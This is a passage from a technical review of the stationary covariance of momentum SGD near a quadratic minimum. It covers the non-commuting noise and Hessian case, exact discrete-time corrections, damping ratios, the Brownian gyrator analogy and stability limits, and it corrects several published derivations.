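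The two equations behind the result are matrix versions of the energy balances derived for one direction in the previous section. Mandt and colleagues treat V as a matrix of kinetic energies and (η/2)(HΣ + ΣH) as a matrix of potential energies. They interpret (1 − β)V = η²C/(2S) as a fluctuation-dissipation relation, which ties the friction to the noise. The balance between kinetic and potential energy follows from the equations for Σ and P alone, so it holds for any C, but the fluctuation-dissipation relation requires the bracket to be zero.

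With a single parameter the bracket is always zero, and the variance is τc/h. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that the discrete update on a one-dimensional quadratic has a unique stationary distribution, which is Gaussian with covariance that scales as 1/(1 − β). *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2019) also reproduces the formula of Mandt and colleagues to first order in the learning rate. In the averaging convention, where the new gradient has weight 1 − β, this first-order covariance does not depend on β. According to the paper, the expansion may fail as β tends to 1.

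### Two kinds of noise

Suppose first that the noise is equally strong in every direction, C = s²I. Then Σ = τs²H⁻¹, and the stationary density is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/(τs²)), which is the Gibbs distribution of the training loss at temperature τs². The parameters vary more along flat directions than along steep ones, and each direction adds the same amount, ½τs², to the average loss.

Now suppose the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, C = σ²H. The equation becomes HΣ + ΣH = 2τσ²H, and its solution is Σ = τσ²I, so the spread is the same in every direction. The restoring force is stronger in steep directions, but so is the noise, and the two effects cancel. A direction with curvature h now adds ½τσ²h to the average loss, so the steep directions account for most of it. Theorists study this case because it arises in linear regression. Kunin and colleagues show that C ≈ σ²H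 near the true parameters when the model is correct and the labels carry noise of variance σ². Whether this case also describes neural networks is an empirical question.

For example, with η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and S = 128, τ is about 0.0039. If s = 1, the standard deviation is 0.0625 in a direction of curvature 1 and 0.00625 in a direction of curvature 100. If σ = 1, it is 0.0625 in both directions.

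Taking the trace of HΣ + ΣH = 2τC shows that the average loss exceeds the loss at the minimum by ½ tr(HΣ) = ½τ tr(C), regardless of how the noise lines up with the curvature. Two minima with the same τ and tr(C) therefore have the same excess loss in this model, even if their curvatures differ.

### Does momentum change only the scale?

Mandt and colleagues conclude that momentum changes the scale of the stationary covariance but not its shape. This conclusion depends on the claim that HP + PᵀH is zero, which they argue for in an appendix. The expression is symmetric, so it must be zero if it is also antisymmetric. To show antisymmetry, they write out the entries and replace the entry of Pᵀ in row i and column k with −Pₖᵢ. By the definition of a transpose, that entry is +Pₖᵢ, and with the sign corrected the argument for antisymmetry fails.

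A two-parameter example shows that the term is not zero in general. Let H be diagonal with curvatures h₁ and h₂, and let P have zeros on the diagonal, p in the upper right corner and −p in the lower left. Since Pᵀ = −P, the expression equals the commutator HP − PH. This matrix is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal and (h₁ − h₂)p in both other corners, so it vanishes only if the curvatures are equal or p is zero.

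The correct equation follows by keeping the term. The antisymmetric balance above gives P = (η/(2(1 − β)))(HΣ − ΣH). In the basis of the Hessian's eigenvectors, where H is diagonal with entries hᵢ, this reads

Pᵢⱼ = η(hᵢ − hⱼ)Σᵢⱼ/(2(1 − β)),

and the commutator HP − PH multiplies it by another factor hᵢ − hⱼ. Putting this and the expression for V into the equation for V, and dividing by η, gives

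[(1 − β)(hᵢ + hⱼ) + η(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(2(1 − β))] Σᵢⱼ = (η/S) Cᵢⱼ.

This is the general solution of the direct model. The difference model of Kunin and colleagues, whose mass is η(1 + β)/2 instead of η, has the same solution except that the squared term is multiplied by (1 + β)/2. In both models, dropping the squared term gives the formula of Mandt and colleagues.

The exact discrete-time equation of Liu and colleagues provides an independent check, since it contains no continuous-time approximation and applies to any C. In the Hessian's eigenbasis, its terms can be regrouped so that one is ηβ(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(1 − β²), which approaches η(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(2(1 − β)) as β tends to 1. Liu and colleagues remark that neglecting terms of order (ηH)² recovers the continuous-time result of Mandt and colleagues. Unless H and C commute, this requires ηh to be small compared with (1 − β)², not just small, because the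 neglected term must be small compared with (1 − β)(hᵢ + hⱼ).

Other work has tended to avoid the difficulty by assuming that H and C commute. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) aims to extend and correct some of the results of Mandt and colleagues without using continuous time, but its result for momentum requires H and C to be simultaneously diagonalisable, which is equivalent. Kunin and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption.

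### How large the missing term is

When i = j the squared term is zero, so the variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian is τCᵢᵢ/hᵢ, as in the simple formula, whatever the off-diagonal entries of C. This is because the equation of motion projected onto one eigenvector involves only that coordinate. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which studies the dependence between batches drawn without replacement, makes the same projection and adds that, when C and H do not commute, these variances are no longer eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The excess loss ½τ tr(C) also stays the same, because the trace of a commutator is zero.

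The correlations between eigenvectors do change. Relative to the formula of Mandt and colleagues, the general solution multiplies Σᵢⱼ by

1 / (1 + η(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(2(1 − β)²(hᵢ + hⱼ))).

If one of the two directions is much flatter than the other, this is approximately 1/(1 + ηh/(2(1 − β)²)), where h is the larger curvature. The table gives its value.

| ηh of the steeper direction | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
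|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Suppose the two curvatures are comparable, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.1, and that η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and the gradient noises in the two directions have a correlation of 0.8. The simple formula then gives a correlation of 0.46 between the two parameters, while the general formula gives 0.10. The simple formula's distribution plots as a visibly tilted ellipse, while the general formula's ellipse is nearly aligned with the Hessian's axes.

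A kick that pushes two directions at once starts them moving together. With little friction, each then oscillates at its own frequency, which is higher where the curvature is larger. After a few swings they are on opposite sides of the minimum as often as on the same side, so the positive and negative contributions to their correlation cancel. With strong friction neither direction oscillates, so both return from the same side and the correlation persists.

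Momentum can therefore change the shape of Σ even when the effective learning rate stays fixed. If α = η/(1 − β) and S are held constant, the bracket in the general solution, divided by 1 − β, becomes (hᵢ + hⱼ) + α(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(2(1 − β)). As β rises, the variances along the Hessian's eigenvectors stay the same, but the correlations between directions of different curvature shrink towards zero. The first-order expansion in *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* does not capture this, because the second term affects Σ only at second order in the learning rate. That term's 1/(1 − β) factor is one reason the expansion can fail near β = 1.

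So the claim that momentum only rescales Σ is safe if H and C commute, or if friction is strong enough in every direction that matters. Mandt and colleagues compared a measured covariance with their theory on a regression that predicts wine quality, and found a close match. But they tested the formula for plain SGD, so the comparison does not test the theory for momentum.

### The damping ratio

How strong is strong enough? Without noise, the position along an eigenvector of the Hessian follows the equation of a damped spring, which in the difference model has mass η(1 + β)/2, friction 1 − β and stiffness h + λ, where λ is the weight decay. Kunin and colleagues describe it by the damping ratio

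ζ = (1 − β)/√(2η(1 + β)(h + λ)).

When ζ > 1, the direction is overdamped and the iterate returns to the minimum along it without oscillating. When ζ < 1, the direction is underdamped and the iterate overshoots. At ζ = 1, critical damping, the iterate returns as quickly as possible without oscillating. Raising the learning rate or momentum lowers ζ, and the batch size has no effect on it.

For β = 0.9 and no weight decay, critical damping in the continuous-time model occurs at ηh = 0.0026. This corresponds to a curvature of about 26 at η = 10⁻⁴, the baseline learning rate in Kunin and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs. The exact heavy-ball update starts to oscillate at ηh = (1 − √β)², which is also 0.0026. For plain SGD, the threshold is ηh = 0.5 in the model and 1 for the exact update, so the damping ratio predicts the onset of oscillation well at high momentum but only roughly without momentum.

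The damping ratio also determines the size of the missing term. Without weight decay, if one of a pair of directions is nearly flat, the correlation is multiplied by 1/(1 + 1/(8ζ²)), where ζ is the damping ratio of the steeper direction. This factor is 8/9 at critical damping, a reduction of 11%. It is a little under 0.5 at ζ = 0.35 and 0.07 at ζ = 0.1. The simple formula is therefore tolerable down to roughly critical damping but fails when ζ is well below that. Since ζ depends on the square root of the curvature, a single network can have directions both above and below critical damping.

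Damping also determines how quickly correlations decay. An underdamped oscillation decays by a factor e in (1 + β)/(1 − β) steps regardless of curvature, which is 19 steps at β = 0.9 and 199 at β = 0.99. An overdamped direction of low curvature takes about (1 − β)/(ηh) steps, as it would under plain SGD at the effective learning rate. Raising β at a fixed effective learning rate leaves τ unchanged, but Mandt and colleagues note that it eventually makes successive positions more strongly correlated, so independent samples from the stationary distribution become harder to obtain. They consider this effect often negligible in practice.

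### The same term in a physics experiment

Physicists call the two-parameter version of this problem the Brownian gyrator. A small particle sits in a trap that is stiffer along one axis than the other, and its environment is hotter along x than along y. If the trap's axes are tilted relative to x and y, the particle keeps circulating around the centre. The trap's stiffness matrix corresponds to H and the unequal temperatures correspond to C. When the trap is tilted, the two matrices do not commute.

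Most studies neglected the particle's mass. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Inertial effects on the Brownian gyrator*, included it and solved for the covariance. With k the average stiffness, u half the difference between the two stiffnesses, γ the friction and m the mass, the correlation between positions along the trap's two axes is kγ²/(kγ² + mu²) times its massless value. The general formula above, applied to two directions with curvatures k − u and k + u, gives the same factor. For the parameters they plot, the factor is 0.55 for a mass of 5 and 0.11 for a mass of 50. As the mass grows, the axes of the density turn towards those of the trap, so inertia in this system changes the shape of the distribution as well as its size.

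Martins, Ben-Yedder and colleagues (2026), in *Role of inertia on the performance of Brownian gyrators*, observed the effect in a silica sphere about 100 nanometres in radius, levitated by a laser in a vacuum chamber. A noisy electric force along x raised the sphere's effective temperature in that direction to 2,360 kelvin, compared with 295 along y. They reduced the friction by lowering the gas pressure from 220 to 8 millibars. The measured cloud of positions tilted towards the hot axis at high pressure but lined up with the trap at low pressure, as it would in equilibrium at the average of the two temperatures. Its tilt and elongation closely matched the theoretical curves.

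Their set-up expresses damping as a quality factor, which is 1/(2ζ) in the notation used here. The formula implies that the correlation between the trap's axes falls to half at a quality factor of k/u, which was about 6. At 23.5, the lowest-friction case they show, it should fall to 6%. The experiment confirms the mathematics that the trap shares with SGD with momentum, but it doesn't involve a neural network, so it cannot show that a network's gradient noise fails to commute with its Hessian.

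### The modified loss

Kunin and colleagues define their modified loss on phase space, in which each point specifies both the parameters θ and the velocities v. With θ measured from the centre of the Gaussian, it is

Ψ(θ, v) = θᵀC⁻¹(H + λI)θ/(η(1 + β)) + ½vᵀC⁻¹v,

and the stationary density is proportional to exp(−κΨ), where κ = S(1 − β²). Reading off the two blocks gives a covariance of τ(H + λI)⁻¹C for the parameters and C/(S(1 − β²)) for the velocities.

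The commuting assumption is necessary here because a covariance matrix must be symmetric, and (H + λI)⁻¹C is symmetric only if H and C commute. If they do not, the modified loss still exists, because any Gaussian is the Gibbs distribution of some quadratic function. But it then contains products of θ and v, and its coefficients come from the general solution.

When C = σ²H and there is no weight decay, the stationary density depends on the parameters only through |θ|², so they spread equally in all directions even if the training loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. With weight decay λ, the variance along a direction of curvature h is τσ²h/(h + λ), which is nearly constant across directions with h much larger than λ and smaller in flatter ones.

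The part that depends on the velocities becomes proportional to vᵀH⁻¹v. Kunin and colleagues call this an implicit regularisation of the velocity, because it gives low probability to fast motion along directions of small curvature, although the training loss contains no such penalty. The name slightly overstates the term's effect. In general the penalty is vᵀC⁻¹v, because velocities are weighted sums of past gradients and so inherit the covariance of the gradient noise. The inverse Hessian comes from the assumption that noise is weak where curvature is small, which on this account is why SGD moves slowly along flat directions. The velocity also averages to zero, so the term doesn't bias the position of the minimum or the choice between minima.

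### Currents that do not stop

Kunin and colleagues find that for momentum SGD the stationary probability current at a point (θ, v) is the density there times the vector

(v, −(2/(η(1 + β)))(H + λI)θ).

This is the velocity field of a set of frictionless springs. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, probability circulates in the plane of position and velocity at an angular frequency of √(2(h + λ)/(η(1 + β))). Kunin and colleagues describe these frequencies as proportional to the eigenvalues, but by their formula they grow with the square root of the eigenvalues.

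Kunin and colleagues classify a stationary state with any non-zero current as one of broken detailed balance, which suggests a system held away from equilibrium. But a system with velocities can have a current at equilibrium. A pendulum in a room at constant temperature is in equilibrium and has such a current, since its position increases whenever its velocity is positive. Chakraborty (2026) notes in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* that underdamped motion may have a non-zero reversible current at equilibrium, meaning a flow that looks the same when time runs backwards and all velocities change sign. When H and C commute, the whole current that Kunin and colleagues find is of this kind. Each direction behaves like a pendulum in its own room, at temperature τcᵢ, and because the directions do not interact, no heat flows between them.

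When H and C do not commute, the parameters circulate irreversibly, and the matrix P measures this circulation. The average angular momentum in the plane of parameters i and j is ⟨θᵢuⱼ − θⱼuᵢ⟩ = 2Pᵢⱼ, which equals η(hᵢ − hⱼ)Σᵢⱼ/(1 − β) in the Hessian's eigenbasis. It is zero for a system in equilibrium. So the correlation that alters the shape of Σ also makes the parameters rotate steadily around the minimum, as the levitated particle does.

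Noise whose covariance changes with position is another source of such currents. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how SGD can settle into a non-equilibrium steady state with persistent currents after the loss has stopped falling, and attributes this partly to the noise depending on the parameters. It also cites recent exact solutions for diagonal linear networks, simple models whose effective weights are products of parameters. In these networks, the full noise of SGD produces phase transitions and broken ergodicity, meaning that a single run need not explore the whole stationary distribution. Neither effect occurs in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with a restoring force and noise in every direction.

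### The dispute over limit cycles

The idea that SGD follows a modified loss is older than the explicit formula. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, modelled SGD without momentum and with noise of any shape. They proved that SGD minimises the average of a potential minus a multiple of the entropy, which rewards spread, and that the potential is generally not the training loss. Their proof assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the leftover force, which drives the current, has no sources or sinks. Neither assumption is needed for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, because Kunin and colleagues construct the potential and the force explicitly and verify both properties.

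Chaudhari and Soatto also claim that SGD converges to limit cycles in deep networks. According to their abstract, the noise is so uneven that the most likely trajectories do not resemble Brownian motion around a critical point. The noise covariance can have a rank as small as 1% of its dimension.

Kunin and colleagues disagree, expecting curves that fill space rather than cycles because a real Hessian has many unrelated eigenvalues. The current's flow lines stay on a level set of the modified loss, and whether they close up depends on the frequencies in the different directions. When weight decay is negligible, a direction with four times the curvature of another oscillates exactly twice as fast, so the path repeats. If it has twice the curvature, the frequency ratio is √2 and the path never returns to its starting point.

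That argument seems right as far as it goes, but it needs qualifying. In the commuting case, the current preserves the energy of each direction separately, so a path that never closes fills only the part of the level set where each of these energies has its starting value. The larger problem is that the two sides are discussing different currents. Chaudhari and Soatto study flow through the space of parameters, while Kunin and colleagues study flow through positions and velocities, and for neural networks they assume that C is proportional to H. When C is constant and proportional to H, the model without velocities has no stationary current. Their phase-space oscillations are therefore not evidence for or against a circulation among the parameters, which would need a noise covariance that does not commute with the Hessian or that varies with position. A training run also doesn't follow a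 single flow line in either model, because friction and noise keep moving it from one to another.

### Where the Gaussian is centred

The averages of θ and u obey d⟨θ⟩/dt = ⟨u⟩ and d⟨u⟩/dt = −(1 − β)⟨u⟩ − ηH⟨θ⟩. Both decay to zero if every curvature is positive. The Gaussian is therefore centred on the original minimum for any η, β, S and C, and the modified loss has its minimum there too. Weight decay moves the centre, but through an explicit term in the update.

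The same result holds for the discrete update. In any stationary state with finite averages, the average velocity must be zero, because otherwise the average position would keep changing. The average gradient must then also be zero. For a quadratic loss this means H⟨θ⟩ = 0, even if the noise is far from Gaussian or depends on position, as long as it averages to zero. Position-dependent noise can skew the distribution and move its peak, but it cannot move the mean.

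A shift of the mean needs a loss that is not quadratic. Take one parameter with L = ½hθ² + (k/6)θ³, so that the curvature, h + kθ, increases to the right when k is positive. Setting the average gradient to zero gives h⟨θ⟩ + (k/2)⟨θ²⟩ = 0, and with ⟨θ²⟩ ≈ τc/h,

⟨θ⟩ ≈ −kτc/(2h²).

On average, the parameter shifts toward the side with lower curvature, by an amount proportional to the temperature. The stationary variance determines the size of this shift, and its direction depends on the third derivative of the loss, which the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model sets to zero.

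## Exact calculation without the continuous-time approximation

The exact covariance of the discrete update shows how large the errors of the two differential equations are, and where they stop being small.

### One direction

Take a direction of curvature h with the minimum at zero, and write the batch gradient as ĝ = hθ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance c/S. The velocity is the last displacement divided by η, so v drops out of the update:

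θₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηh)θₖ − βθₖ₋₁ − ηεₖ.

In the stationary state, let q be the average of θₖ² and r the average of θₖθₖ₋₁. Neither depends on k. Multiplying the recursion by θₖ and averaging removes the noise, because εₖ comes from a fresh batch, and leaves r = (1 + β − ηh)q − βr. Hence

r = (1 − ηh/(1 + β)) q.

Squaring the recursion and averaging gives a second equation:

q = (1 + β − ηh)²q + β²q − 2β(1 + β − ηh)r + η²c/S.

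Putting in r and collecting terms,

q = (τc/h) · 1/(1 − ηh/(2(1 + β))).

The exact variance is the continuous-time variance τc/h times a correction factor that depends only on ηh and β. A finite step always widens the distribution. For ηh = 0.1, the correction increases the variance by about 5% without momentum and by less than 3% at β = 0.9.

### The matrix equation

With many parameters, q and r become the matrices ⟨θₖθₖᵀ⟩ = Σ and ⟨θₖθₖ₋₁ᵀ⟩. Liu and colleagues solve for the second in terms of the first, as above, and arrive at

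(1 − β)(HΣ + ΣH) − η(1 + β²)/(1 − β²) · HΣH + ηβ/(1 − β²) · (H²Σ + ΣH²) = (η/S) C.

The first group of terms is the simple formula of Mandt and colleagues. The other two come from the finite step. In the eigenbasis of the Hessian the equation splits into one equation for each entry of Σ:

[(1 − β)(hᵢ + hⱼ) + ηβ(hᵢ − hⱼ)²/(1 − β²) − η(1 − β)hᵢhⱼ/(1 + β)] Σᵢⱼ = (η/S) Cᵢⱼ.

The squared difference is the discrete counterpart of the term that the simple formula leaves out when H and C do not commute. The product hᵢhⱼ has no counterpart in continuous time, and it is what widens the distribution. If H and C commute, the solution is

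Σ = τ C H⁻¹ (I − ηH/(2(1 + β)))⁻¹.

The derivation does not expand in powers of η, so the steps need not be small. It uses only the mean and covariance of the noise, so Σ is correct even if the noise is not Gaussian. The stationary distribution is Gaussian if the noise is, but can otherwise have another shape. The noise covariance can also depend on the position if C is its average over the stationary distribution. C then depends on Σ, so the two have to be solved for together.

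The exact calculation still assumes a quadratic loss, independent batches and a stationary state with finite variance. Most training code draws batches without replacement, so they are not independent. On the existence of a stationary state with finite variance, *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (2026) gives contraction conditions for the joint state of parameters and momentum that allow position-dependent noise at any fixed β below 1.

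For plain SGD, *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) correctly treats the continuous Lyapunov equation as the small-step limit of the discrete one. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) finds that the discrete and continuous descriptions first differ at order η² and argues that this difference can change the dynamics qualitatively.

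### An example with two directions

Let η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and S = 1. The curvatures are 1 and 2, the gradient noise has variance 1 in each direction, and the covariance between the two noises is 0.8. The brackets in the exact equation are then

- for Σ₁₁: 0.2 − 0.0053 = 0.1947
- for Σ₂₂: 0.4 − 0.0211 = 0.3789
- for Σ₁₂: 0.3 + 0.4737 − 0.0105 = 0.7632

Dividing 0.1, 0.1 and 0.08 by these gives the last column of the table. The general continuous formula is that of the direct model.

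| Quantity | Simple continuous formula | General continuous formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁₁ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Σ₂₂ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.264 |
| Σ₁₂ | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Excess loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.521 |

Both continuous formulas get the variances right to within about 5%, but the simple one overestimates the covariance by a factor of two and a half. The difference model gives 0.103, slightly closer than the direct model. The simple formula ignores the fact that directions with different oscillation periods fall out of step. Here the periods are about 20 and 14 steps, so two directions that start together are a quarter of a cycle apart after 11 steps.

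The effective learning rate in this example is 1. Plain SGD with η = 1 has the same τ, and therefore the same variances in continuous time. Its exact variance is 1.0 along the first direction, about twice that of momentum SGD, and diverges along the second. Matching effective learning rates is reliable only when plain SGD is far from instability.

### Where the approximation breaks

Without noise, the recursion has solutions proportional to zᵏ, where

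z² − (1 + β − ηh)z + β = 0.

The two roots become complex when ηh exceeds (1 − √β)², the onset of oscillation given earlier. The exact formula for the variance is smooth at this point.

The variance approximation fails only at much larger ηh. Both roots lie inside the unit circle exactly when 0 < ηh < 2(1 + β). At the upper limit one root reaches −1, so the iterate jumps from one side of the minimum to the other without getting closer, and the noise accumulates. The table gives the ratio of the exact variance to τc/h.

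| ηh | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 | 20.0 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| 3 | diverges | diverges | 4.75 |

The continuous formula has no divergence. Liu and colleagues call ηh < 2(1 + β) only a necessary condition for stability and leave the sufficient one to future work. For a single learning rate and noise that does not depend on θ, however, *Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* had already shown in 2019 that the condition is also sufficient. It covers a family of methods that includes plain SGD, heavy-ball momentum and a form of Nesterov's method, and its stability region for heavy-ball momentum is the same interval after conversion to the present convention.

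At equal learning rate η, momentum raises the largest stable curvature by a factor of 1 + β, which is less than 2. At equal effective learning rate, it raises it by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9.

### Simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the formulas on quadratic losses with artificial noise. In one dimension, with h = 1 and noise of variance 1, they measured the variance of θ across 10,000 independent runs after 1,000 steps, which gives a standard error of about 1.4% for a Gaussian. The exact formula matched the measurements over the whole stable range, including near ηh = 2, where the variance diverges. The continuous-time formula was acceptable only for ηh below 1. The exact formula matched equally well when the noise came from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom or a skewed chi-squared distribution with 3.

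A two-dimensional experiment with curvatures of 1 and 0.1 showed no noticeable deviation from the exact theory. At η = 1.5, the exact formulas give a variance of 3 along the steep direction and 8.1 along the flat one, whereas the continuous-time approximation gives 0.75 and 7.5. The cloud of parameters is stretched along the steep direction compared with the continuous-time prediction.

For momentum they set ηh = 2.75, where plain SGD diverges. As they lowered β, the variance blew up at β = 0.375, where 2(1 + β) = 2.75. With ηh = 1 the variance does not diverge, but the continuous formula remains inaccurate even as β approaches 1. The correction factor tends to 4/3, so the formula is a quarter too low in that limit.

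The theory matched experiments less closely with real batch noise. On a linear regression with 1,000 data points and batches of 100, with the noise covariance C assumed proportional to the Hessian, the discrete theory slightly overestimated the variance but was still much more accurate than the continuous one. The momentum runs showed the same pattern, with worse agreement as the fluctuations grew. Liu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the assumed form of C, and nothing in the covariance equation contradicts this.

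### The excess loss

As in continuous time, the off-diagonal entries of C do not affect the variances. Summing ½hᵢΣᵢᵢ over directions gives the average loss above the minimum, for any C:

½ tr(HΣ) = η/(4(1 − β)S) · tr[(I − ηH/(2(1 + β)))⁻¹ C].

For small steps the excess loss tends to η tr(C)/(4(1 − β)S), which is the continuous model's value ½τ tr(C) and does not depend on curvature. At larger learning rates the excess loss is higher at a sharp minimum than at a flat one with the same tr(C). In the two-direction example it is 0.521 instead of 0.500.

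*Understanding the Role of Momentum in Stochastic Gradient Methods* had found the first curvature-dependent term earlier by expanding in the learning rate. In the present convention it is

η² tr(HC)/(8(1 − β²)S),

which brings the example to 0.520. In the averaging convention, where the leading term does not contain β, momentum multiplies the curvature term by (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 1/19 at β = 0.9. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) draws the moral that momentum does not reduce the noise at leading order, contrary to a common heuristic. It removes most of what the finite step adds, and that is worth having only if the finite step adds much.

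### Relations that hold for any loss

The relation that served earlier to test the mass in the difference model, which Yaida derived from stationarity alone, holds for any loss. For plain SGD it reads

⟨θ · ∇L⟩ = ½η⟨|ĝ|²⟩,

and momentum puts ½(1 + β)η⟨v²⟩ on the right. In one direction the relation follows from r above, since the mean squared step is 2(q − r) = 2ηhq/(1 + β). Near a quadratic minimum the left side is twice the excess loss, so the excess loss equals ¼(1 + β)η⟨v²⟩. One can therefore estimate it from the velocity alone, without knowing H, C or the position of the minimum.

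Yaida checked the relation with batches of 100 on a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST without momentum and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9. Running averages of the two sides of the relation converged to each other, more slowly at lower learning rates. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for stationarity, though it can still guide the learning rate. Training with a schedule that cut the learning rate by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1% reached about the same accuracy as training with a preset schedule.

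Requiring the average loss to be the same before and after an update gives a second relation. For plain SGD it is

⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2)⟨tr(H C̃)⟩ + terms of order η²,

where C̃ is the average of ĝĝᵀ over batches. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the left side is proportional to η at small learning rates, so a bend in the curve means that the loss is not quadratic over the region SGD explores, or that the noise is not constant there. For the perceptron the measured curve was straight up to about η = 0.01. For the convolutional network, measured with the corresponding expression for momentum, it was already bent at about 0.001. This is the most serious limit on everything above. The exact covariance is exact for a quadratic loss, and at ordinary learning rates this network did not see one.

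### When the noise grows with the distance

In regression the gradient noise is larger further from the minimum, because the errors on individual examples are larger there. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, put this into the matrix equation for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and noisy labels, and solved for Σ and C together. For a single parameter, their solution implies that the variance is finite only if

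ηh < 2(1 + β) / (1 + 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)S)).

| Batch size S | Limit on ηh, β = 0 | Limit on ηh, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 1.88 | 1.74 |
| 128 | 1.97 | 2.93 |
| very large | 2 | 3.8 |

With this kind of noise, momentum lowers the largest stable η when batches are small, because it lets the parameters drift further for a given η and the noise grows with the drift. More parameters lower the limit further. With 100 directions of equal curvature and S = 32, the largest stable effective learning rate is 0.62/h with β = 0.9 and 0.48/h without momentum. Momentum therefore raises it by a factor of 1.3, compared with 19 under constant noise.

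The distribution is no longer Gaussian either. For plain SGD with one parameter, Ziyin and colleagues estimate that the tails of the distribution follow a power law with index 2S/(ηh) − S. The variance becomes infinite when the index falls to 2, which happens at ηh = 2/(1 + 2/S), the same limit as in the table.

A common rule of thumb is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which keeps τ fixed. In the solution of Ziyin and colleagues, every effect of small batches depends on η and S only through η/S, so only the finite-step correction, which depends on η alone, breaks the rule. They use this correction to explain why the rule fails at large learning rates. They attribute its failure at small batch sizes to a 1/S² term with no matching factor of η, but that term does contain η, inside the factor they call κ. If the rule also fails for small batches at small learning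 rates, the cause lies outside this model.

### Does a large step shrink the parameters?

For plain SGD with noise of equal strength in all directions, Liu and colleagues derive a stationary covariance proportional to [H(2I − ηH)]⁻¹. Inverting it gives H − (η/2)H² in the exponent of the stationary density, so the finite step lets the parameters spread further from the minimum in steep directions, as their simulations also show. They mistakenly write the exponent with H + (η/2)H², and conclude that a large learning rate acts like an extra weight decay.

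Ziyin and colleagues use this argument to explain why, in linear regression with clean labels, the weight decay that minimises the test loss can be negative when the learning rate is large. Their formulas suggest a simpler explanation. With clean labels and no weight decay, the test loss is zero whenever SGD is stable, so a negative value can be best only where SGD would otherwise diverge. There it restores stability by lowering every curvature. They also found that logistic regression on MNIST, with a learning rate of 1.5 and batches of 32, performed best with negative weight decay, which fits either explanation.

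### Moment equations at finite step size

The exact covariance describes the end state near one minimum. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) derive equations that cover the whole course of training and keep the finite-step effects. They follow the probability distribution of the parameters over many runs of SGD and expand its change over one step to second order in both time and the size of the step, whereas diffusion models keep only the first order in time. Multiplying this expansion by θ and by θθᵀ, averaging, and letting each step last a time η gives equations for the mean and covariance. To close these equations, they neglect third and higher cumulants, which amounts to treating the distribution as a fairly narrow Gaussian.

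With D = d/dt + (η/2)d²/dt², and leaving out a term that couples the gradient noise to third derivatives of the loss, the covariance obeys

DΣ = −(HΣ + ΣH) + η⟨H_B Σ H_B⟩ + ηC/S,

where H_B is the Hessian of one batch's loss. (The mean descends the loss plus ½ tr(ΣH), an effective loss that matters for movement along valleys.) The second derivative in D is the inertia that Kunin and colleagues found for plain SGD, a mass of η/2.

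Suppose first that every batch has the same Hessian and there is no gradient noise. Along one direction the equation becomes

Dq = −h(2 − ηh)q.

The right-hand side is the exact change of q in one step of gradient descent, [(1 − ηh)² − 1]q, divided by η. It is positive when h exceeds 2/η, so the spread grows. An ordinary diffusion model has −2hq instead, which is negative at every positive curvature, so it predicts stability even where SGD diverges. The second-order equation of Li and colleagues has the same problem because it expands the shrinkage per step in powers of ηh, and that series converges only for ηh below 1. If we add constant gradient noise back, the stationary solution is the exact variance of plain SGD derived above.

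Batches also differ in curvature. If the curvature of a single example varies with variance ρh², the variance of the parameters diverges at

h = 2/(η(1 + ρ/S)),

apart from a small correction from the third derivatives. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and one parameter, ρ = 2, which reproduces the β = 0 column of the last table. Schmid and Murray tested the threshold on a network with 545 parameters and η = 0.1. They displaced copies of it slightly along the sharpest direction, took one step, and measured whether the displacement grew. The formula captured the lowering of the threshold at smaller batch sizes, and the third-derivative correction changed it by less than 1%. It is a threshold for the variance, which rare runs can dominate, so a typical run can stay bounded somewhat beyond it.

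They tested the full equations in two settings:

- **A linear network with two layers and eight parameters, 800 runs.** At large learning rates and small batches the equations predicted the loss curves much better than gradient flow. They also got the timing of the bursts in parameter spread right, but overestimated their height, increasingly so as the batches shrank and the distribution became skewed.
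- **A nonlinear network with 4,753 parameters, trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, 256 runs of 200 steps.** The predicted mean agreed with the measured one to within sampling error. Leaving out the covariance made the error 4 to 13% larger, more for smaller batches. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured one over two orders of magnitude. At the smallest batch size, 32, some of the ensembles diverged and the prediction broke down.

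These are small networks because the method needs the full covariance and Hessian matrices. Whether it keeps its accuracy at realistic sizes is unknown.

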